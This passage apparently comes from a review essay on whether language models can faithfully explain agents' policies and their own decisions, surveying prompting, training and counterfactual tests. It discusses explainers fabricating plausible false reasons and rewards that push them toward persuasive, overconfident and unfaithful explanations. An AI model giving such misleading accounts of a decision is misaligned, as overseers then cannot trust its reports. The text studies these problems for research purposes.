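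The fidelity scores also reflect errors other than fabrication, because any explanation that scores 0 for soundness automatically scores 0 for fidelity. For example, an explainer might correctly name the spacecraft's tilt as the main influence on the policy but name the wrong engine for correcting it. Its explanation would score 0 for fidelity, although its only mistake is about physics.

The soundness score also assumes that the agent acted sensibly. The scoring guide gives 0 to the statement "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad" because it contradicts the agent's goal, but the statement could be accurate for a badly trained agent. The instructions for criticizing drafts also forbid criticizing the agent's action. These rules are reasonable for agents that play well, but under them, an explainer for the German grid agent would be rewarded for defending that agent's mistakes.

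### Instructions to keep to the data

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an explainer fabricates less when told to cite a policy's action probabilities and terms, or when told to say if the record doesn't determine the reason. Belouadah and colleagues could have supplied the probabilities, because they trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, which produces policies that give a probability for each action. The remedies that Raval and colleagues proposed for the grid agent are also untested.

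The closest evidence comes from tasks in which language models write or build something from supplied data. In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), they received written descriptions or event logs of processes and had to turn them into formal process models. Some processes were unusual, so a language model that relied on general knowledge would get them wrong. Standard prompts led to 27 clear hallucinations from the descriptions and 20 from the logs. Telling the language models to adhere strictly to the input reduced these numbers to 13 and 10. With this instruction, o3 improved markedly, but grok-3-fast still hallucinated often.

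In a larger experiment, better prompting had almost no effect. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short lists of facts to turn into sentences. Some facts were true, some were false and some were about invented people or places. The basic prompt already told the models to use only the given information, infer nothing and preserve every number. A second version also told them to treat the facts as authoritative, even when these seemed false, and not to correct them.

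The addition lowered the average faithfulness score by 0.012 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 88 per cent of the outputs received the same score as before, and nearly half were identical word for word. Llama 4 Scout's average fell by 0.19, and the average for Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, rose by 0.12. The other seven models' averages changed by at most 0.03. The researchers attribute the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian, a language with few speakers.

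The two results are compatible because the process experiment compared a strict instruction with a standard prompt, while Kochelka and colleagues added a stricter instruction to an already strict prompt. The first strict instruction may remove many of the errors, leaving few for a stricter one to remove. There was also little room for improvement, because the two largest models already scored at least 4.9 out of 5 with the basic prompt. Still, strict wording did not prevent every error. When the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout replaced it with the true year, 1620.

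Explaining a decision is probably more like modelling a process than restating facts. The explainer has to connect several facts, and a familiar story may fit them better than the correct one. That would be a reason to expect a grounding instruction to help, but its effect could be quite different when the explanation is of a policy.

Longer prompts make it harder to tell which instruction worked. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on 959 questions, some with misleading context, and repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to stay faithful to the context. The new prompt simultaneously changed how much the models used the context, how much they relied on outside knowledge and how often they declined to answer, so the researchers could not attribute the results to any one clause in it. A designer who adds a long paragraph of rules against fabrication would have the same problem.

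Instructions to trust the record can also make an explainer less useful for oversight. The grid agent's explainers never questioned the false demand readings, and an explainer told to treat every reading as authoritative would probably be even less likely to do so. A narrower instruction may help, one that requires the explainer to report the policy's numbers accurately but allows it to say that a reading looks wrong.

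### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test whether grounding instructions work for policies by varying the instruction and the evidence independently. Half the prompts would include only the state and the action as evidence. The other half would also include the action probabilities, the terms and how the policy chose its action. Within each half, some prompts would include only an ordinary request for an explanation, and others would add a grounding instruction.

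The following numbers are invented to show how to read the results. Each is the percentage of explanations that contain at least one false claim about the policy.

| Evidence in the prompt | Ordinary request | With grounding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| State and action only | 60 | 40 |
| Full record | 20 | 15 |

In this example, the instruction lowers the figure by 20 percentage points when the explainer has little evidence, but by only 5 when it has the full record. Adding the record without the instruction lowers it by 40 points. A designer who made both changes would see a fall of 45 points and could easily give the instruction too much credit. The two effects measured separately add up to 60 points, more than the combined fall, because either change alone would prevent some of the same errors.

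The researchers would have the full record in every condition, so they could count errors against it even when the explainer hadn't seen it. The categories in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) would work well for this:

- An *incorrect* claim contradicts the data, such as "safety favoured overtaking".
- A claim is *not checkable* if the data can't confirm or refute it, such as "the passengers were in a hurry".
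- A *misleading* claim gives the wrong impression in context, such as "it stopped for safety", which leaves out the other terms and the random draw.

A fourth category covers any other problem.

The score should count how many of the necessary facts an explanation gives, as well as its false claims. For the car that stopped, the necessary facts are the low probability of stopping, the effect of safety and the random draw. If only false claims counted, an explainer could avoid them by always replying that the record doesn't show the reason. That reply is correct when the prompt contains only the state and the action, but it is a failure when the prompt contains the full record.

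All four conditions may have similar scores if the explainer can guess the reason for a typical action. The test therefore also needs some unusual policies, such as one for a car that is rewarded for staying close to lorries, and some unlikely actions by ordinary policies. The unusual policies would show whether the explainer relies on general knowledge, and the unlikely actions would show whether it mentions chance.

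The instruction has at least three parts: use only the supplied numbers, cite the probability of the action, and say when the record doesn't determine the reason. Researchers could test each part alone, all three together and none of them. With two levels of evidence, that makes ten conditions. They could also add a neutral paragraph of the same length to some prompts, to check whether any effect comes from the wording or just from the extra text. Jaaouine and King (2025) used a similar control in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, where they compared repeating an abstract's key sentences with repeating randomly chosen ones.

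If a language model extracts the claims for a program to check, as in He and Martens's work, researchers should check a sample of its extractions by hand in every condition, because its errors may depend on what they are testing. Kochelka and colleagues found that false input lowered faithfulness by 0.05 points when Kimi K3 was the judge, and by 0.18 when DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the same texts. Kimi's judgments agreed more closely with people's, so the larger effect came mostly from the choice of judge.

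Asking models for an overall verdict would be even riskier. In the experiment by Belouadah and colleagues, a panel of three language models recognized only 66 per cent of the unsound explanations and rated 18 per cent of them fully sound. People's helpfulness ratings could not replace the count either, since Zhang and colleagues found that these ratings were generally unrelated to whether an explanation contained fabrications.

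Testing whether better prompting reduces fabrication would take a much larger experiment than most of those run on policies so far. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in fabrication from 20 to 15 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 900 explanations in each condition. They could use fewer if every condition covered the same decisions. Belouadah and colleagues had 45 explanations per model and method in each environment, which is enough to show that Llama 3.1 8B explains Lunar Lander badly but not to detect a difference of five percentage points.

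Cost should not be an obstacle, since a program can generate any number of driving decisions with exact records. Writing and grading 900 explanations for each of ten conditions would cost about 36 US dollars per model, at the price per narrative that Zytek and colleagues paid. Checking the sample by hand would take additional time.

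## Training models to explain decisions, including their own

Training can improve explanations more than prompting does, at least for small models. Belouadah and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models explained the simulated spacecraft better than the same models did with either prompting method. But training needs a target, which can be a score for each explanation or a correct answer to imitate. If the target is whatever readers like, the explainer will learn to give plausible explanations, which may not be faithful. Researchers have therefore looked for targets that depend on what the policy or model actually does.

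### An explainer that never sees the action

One such target is how well an explanation helps predict the decision. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer to analyze a decision from its context alone, which for a game-playing agent is the record of earlier states, actions and rewards. A second language model reads the context and the analysis and assigns a probability to each available action. The explainer earns more reward when the action the agent took gets a higher probability. It isn't given that action, because otherwise it could earn the full reward by stating it.

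People disagree about how convincing an explanation is, and Yang and colleagues wanted the reward to reflect this. They used three small language models as readers and trained a *rectified flow* on the probabilities these models produced. A rectified flow is a network that turns random noise into samples from a learned distribution, here a range of plausible reader judgements. The reward is the average of these judgements. Each sentence also gets its own reward, based on how much it raises the score of the true action.

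To test the explanations, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o read them and infer the decision. The table shows how often it was right.

| Task | This method | Best other training method | o3-mini, not trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battles in StarCraft II | 76.4% | 72.2% | 45.5% |
| Professional exam questions | 77.2% | 75.3% | 70.7% |
| Maths word problems | 80.4% | 76.3% | 73.9% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 12 percentage points when the readers' judgements served directly as the reward, without the flow. In a test on the maths problems, 45 people inferred 89.2 per cent of the answers from this method's explanations and 63.5 per cent from those of the next best method tested.

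Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that the flow can recover human judgements from the noisy judgements of language models. Their error bound can't be right, because it is zero when the flow fits the noisy judgements perfectly and the designer has guessed the size of the noise correctly. Such a flow would also reproduce the noise, and by the paper's own lemma the resulting error is σ√n, where σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of actions. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

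### Predictive text can be unfaithful

An explainer can earn this reward by guessing the action and writing whatever argument will lead a reader to the same guess. The false battery explanation for the clock-driven vacuum cleaner would earn nearly the full reward on ordinary evenings. Training might even favour it over the true explanation, because readers already expect a low battery to send a robot home and so need less persuading.

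Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o relied on explicit statements of the decision by masking them before it read the text. Its accuracy fell by only 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, so most of the information came from the reasoning. This rules out explanations that only state the action, but not explanations that justify it with false reasons.

For the exam questions and maths problems, it isn't clear that there is a policy for the explanations to be faithful to. In the paper's printed examples, the decision to recover is the correct answer, so an explainer can do well by solving the problem and giving reasons for the answer, without showing how any system reached it. The StarCraft results are better evidence that the explainer learned something about a particular policy. It beat o3-mini by 31 percentage points there, compared with about 6 on each of the other two tasks, where general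 knowledge is more useful.

The reward also encourages overconfidence when the policy samples its actions, because it is roughly the probability that the reader gives to the action taken. If an explanation of the overtaking car leads the reader to exactly the policy's probabilities, the average reward is 0.554² + 0.371² + 0.075² = 0.45. If the explanation instead convinces the reader that the car was certain to overtake, the average reward rises to 0.55. Training would therefore push the explainer to overstate how strongly the policy favoured overtaking. Rewarding the logarithm of the reader's probability would remove this incentive, because the average reward would then be highest when the reader's probabilities match the policy's.

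### Planting preferences and asking for them

When a model explains its own decisions, experimenters usually have no readable formula to compare the explanation with. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by first training a formula into the model. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

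Suppose Macbeth's weights are +60 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height. On a standard scale, flat A is larger than flat B by 0.5 and its ceilings are higher by 0.2. Flat A therefore scores higher by 60 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.2 = 22, so he picks it. This breaks the decision down term by term, as in the car example.

The experiment had four stages:

1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
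2. The models made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights the models were actually using. These correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.
3. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. They couldn't see any of their choices while doing so.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the models again, on correct reports for half of the decision-makers, and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

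The table gives the correlation between the weights that the models reported and those that their choices revealed, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Reports about | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, by the original model without them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
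| Unplanted weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unplanted weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is the control. A random preference for small flats with low ceilings can't be guessed from common sense, and the original models failed to guess it. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned something from the choices and been able to report it in numbers. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found between the weights people report and the weights they actually use is about 0.80.

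If the weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would still mean that about 32 per cent of the reported weights had the wrong sign, and a correlation of 0.74 would mean about 24 per cent. The true agreement may be somewhat better, because the researchers estimated each decision-maker's five weights from only 50 choices, and errors in those estimates lower the correlation.

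To explain a choice, the model would also have to multiply each correct weight by the difference between the options and compare the results, which the experiment didn't ask it to do. The weights alone aren't enough because if floor area has the largest weight but the two flats are the same size, floor area contributes nothing to the decision.

The last two rows test how far the training carries over. The models chose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using the preferences they already attributed to each character. Training on reports about planted weights also made reports about the weights behind these choices more accurate. But common sense could help here, since a reasonable guess about Jean Valjean's taste in cereal may match the model's own. The experiment didn't have another model make the same reports, so it can't separate knowledge of the model's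 own weights from better guessing.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examined their own workings. Fine-tuning the models on the choices may also have taught them to describe the preferences behind those choices. Because the prompts told the models to imagine being Macbeth, they could also have learned a fact about Macbeth's taste and used it both to make the choices and to describe the preferences.

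### Training a model on its own internal workings

Other targets come from inside the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first used interpretability methods to measure what a model was doing, then trained language models to state the results in words. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word fragment. Li and colleagues asked three kinds of question about a model:

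- *What does a feature represent?* A feature is a pattern in the activations. If one is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
- *What would change if some activations were replaced?* As the model completes "Paris is the capital of", the experimenter inserts activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer will change, and to what.
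- *What would change without part of the input?* The model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to predict the answer without the hint.

The researchers kept the model under study fixed and trained either a copy of it or a different model as the explainer. The table shows how often the explainers correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

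| Question | Model under study | Copy of that model | Other model | Copy without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Replaced activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The copy outperformed Qwen and Llama in every comparison, although all three were trained on the same data about the model under study. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

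Their results for features suggest a more limited interpretation, in which a closely related model can interpret activations about as well as the model itself, while an unrelated model must first learn how they correspond to its own. A language model rated the descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's features at 76 out of 100 when a copy of the model wrote them and 70 when Qwen did. But the older Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions both scored 77. For Gemma 2 9B's features, the model's instruction-following version scored 57 and a copy of the model itself scored 43. Explainers generally did better the more closely their activations resembled those of the model under study.

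The hint questions don't involve reading activations. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the same question with the hint removed. This gives it an advantage over Llama, but the copy can make the prediction without any information about how Qwen reached its answer. Something similar may explain much of the result for replaced activations. When Li and colleagues left the inserted activations out of the explainer's input, the copy of Qwen still scored 59.9 per cent, higher than the 54.1 per cent Llama scored with them included.

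### Measuring the effects of prompt edits

Hints are a narrow test, because the experimenter already knows which part of the prompt might matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of tens of thousands of prompts 30 times.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
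3. The second model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, and the first model answers each version again. The system measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge scores how well the measurements support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The error came from the input names, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Adding a comment that explained what the inputs did hardly helped, and 73 per cent of the answers were still wrong.

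This counterfactual test compares probabilities instead of single outcomes. Karvonen and colleagues turned each measurement into a claim that an edit changes the behaviour. They counted the claim as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they discarded the cases in between. They also kept the written explanations but did not treat them as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

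To save money, they measured the training data with 10 answers per version instead of 30, which adds some noise. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, two sets of 10 answers will still differ by 50 percentage points or more about 4 per cent of the time, whereas two sets of 30 will almost never differ by that much.

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, each on such data about itself. One version of each model learned to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and another learned to write an explanation with the supporting experiments. The researchers then tested them on two kinds of cue that the training had not targeted. In one, a user gives their own verdict on a personal dispute before asking who was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question comes with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The cue had changed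 the model's answer in half of the cases.

The table gives accuracy calculated from the published error rates. An explanation is correct if it cites the cue as a reason when the cue affected the decision and leaves the cue out when it had no effect. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Model and cue | Prediction before training | Prediction after | Explanation before training | Explanation after |
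|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's verdict | 50.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50.0% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's verdict | 50.0% | 55.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59.0% | 72.0% | 67.5% | 70.5% |

Training on predictions helped in every case, and the improvement carried over to new conversations, including some from a different source. Training on explanations helped only the larger model. The smaller one learned to cite the user's verdict as a cause about as often when it didn't matter (82 per cent of cases) as when it did (84 per cent). Before training, it had almost never mentioned the verdict, so testing only the cases where the verdict mattered would have made its explanations seem far more faithful after training.

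Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped weak readers but made strong readers less accurate, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues found explanations helpful in a simpler setting, where models classified cases described by tables of attributes.

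The difference may be partly because a yes-or-no question names the possible cause, while an explainer asked "why?" has to find it among everything in the prompt. The training targets also differed in quality, since the yes-or-no answers came from measurements but the explanations were written by a language model.

Reading the model's activations didn't help with this task either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that turn activations into words, and it predicted the effects of edits no better than from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The researchers warn in their post about the work that a statement about what a model believed often implies a causal claim. For example, saying that a model saw a shortcut as legitimate suggests that it would not have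 taken the shortcut otherwise. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

### Whether an explanation is sufficient

CHIVE tests whether changing a factor alters the behaviour. An explanation can also be tested by checking whether the factors it mentions are enough to produce the output. A factor is *necessary* if the output changes without it, and *sufficient* if the output stays the same when only that factor remains. A factor can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, a vehicle might turn right whenever its sign gives the direction "right" or a distance of 10 miles. If the sign gives both, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

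*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies both tests to models' explanations. The models chose their top three factors from a fixed list. The experimenters then removed each factor to test whether it was necessary, and kept it while removing the others to test whether it was sufficient. The three factors a model cited were not reliably the three strongest by either test, and how well its ranking agreed with the measurements varied by model and task.

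Removing factors is difficult when an explanation is free text. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proposes a measure called SCSuff, for self-consistent sufficiency. The model first generates other inputs that its explanation would fit. SCSuff then uses information theory to score whether the explanation is enough to account for the model's output across those inputs. For example, if a model attributes a loan rejection to the applicant's low income, it would generate other applicants with low incomes. If it would accept many of them, the explanation is incomplete.

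Nguyen and colleagues prove that the same explanation can be sufficient for one set of inputs but not for another. For the vacuum cleaner, "the battery was low" is sufficient if the set includes only ordinary evenings, but not if it also includes a low battery at half past eight. Having the model generate the inputs makes the choice of inputs explicit, and the experimenter does not need to suspect a particular bias in advance.

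Nguyen and colleagues found that models' explanations were generally insufficient, and that sufficiency was only weakly correlated with model size and accuracy. The highest and lowest sufficiency scores could be predicted from the model's activations at the final token, which might help developers detect explanations that leave too much out.

A high score still wouldn't prove that an explanation is faithful, so the measure is more useful for finding incomplete explanations than for confirming true ones. If a model always pairs low batteries with late hours, every input it generates from "the battery was low" will have a late hour too, and the explanation will look sufficient even if the decision depended only on the hour. An explanation that repeated the entire input would also be sufficient, but it wouldn't show which part mattered.

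### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Training clearly improves some kinds of self-report. Researchers dispute whether a trained model draws on privileged access to itself or has just learned, from many examples, how a model like itself tends to behave. In the usual test, researchers train two models on identical data about one of them. If the model learning about itself does better, it must have some advantage beyond the data.

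Li and colleagues found that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, but Karvonen and colleagues found none, using versions of the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims about itself and the same number about the other. Each model predicted the effects of edits equally well whether the data were about itself or the other model. Claude Opus 4.8, which wasn't trained on these data, did about as well by reading the conversations.

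Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the conflict. The advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues had earlier also found no advantage in tests with hints. Or varied conversations may require much more training data, because a model has to learn how the model under study generally behaves before inside information can add anything.

The tasks also differ in how easily a model can work out its response to a changed prompt. When a question includes a hint, the model can answer again without it, which takes one step. To judge whether renaming two inputs would change a long explanation of some code, it would have to simulate the edited prompt and a set of new answers, then reply with a single "yes" or "no". A model could therefore have an advantage on only the first task without inspecting its own reasons on either. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar objection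 to an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own outputs better than other models did. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could succeed there by working out its response and then describing it.

The evidence for privileged access to reasons is therefore weak, although a model seems to have an advantage in predicting its own short answers. Much of this is compatible with Sarkar's view that a model's explanation of itself is an output like any other, but his conclusion that models cannot explain themselves doesn't follow. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment reported planted weights that they had never been told, and training made the reports more accurate. A model can explain its decision correctly without privileged access to how it made it, just as an outside explainer can be right about a policy it has studied.

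Plunkett and colleagues' design could provide a sharper test. Researchers could plant random weights in one model, then train that model and a second one on the same record of the first model's choices and weights for some decision-makers. Both would then report the weights for decision-makers that were missing from the record. The second model would have no information about those weights, so only the first could do better than chance. The researchers could also check whether the first model's reports stayed accurate when it had to answer at once, to tell whether it consulted its weights or imagined a series of choices and inferred the weights from them.

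Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, so the correct answers in the data, which describe the model before training, may no longer apply. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training a copy and leaving the model under study unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model's responses to ordinary conversations. The trained model's everyday behaviour then stayed almost the same, but its predictions about itself became no more accurate.
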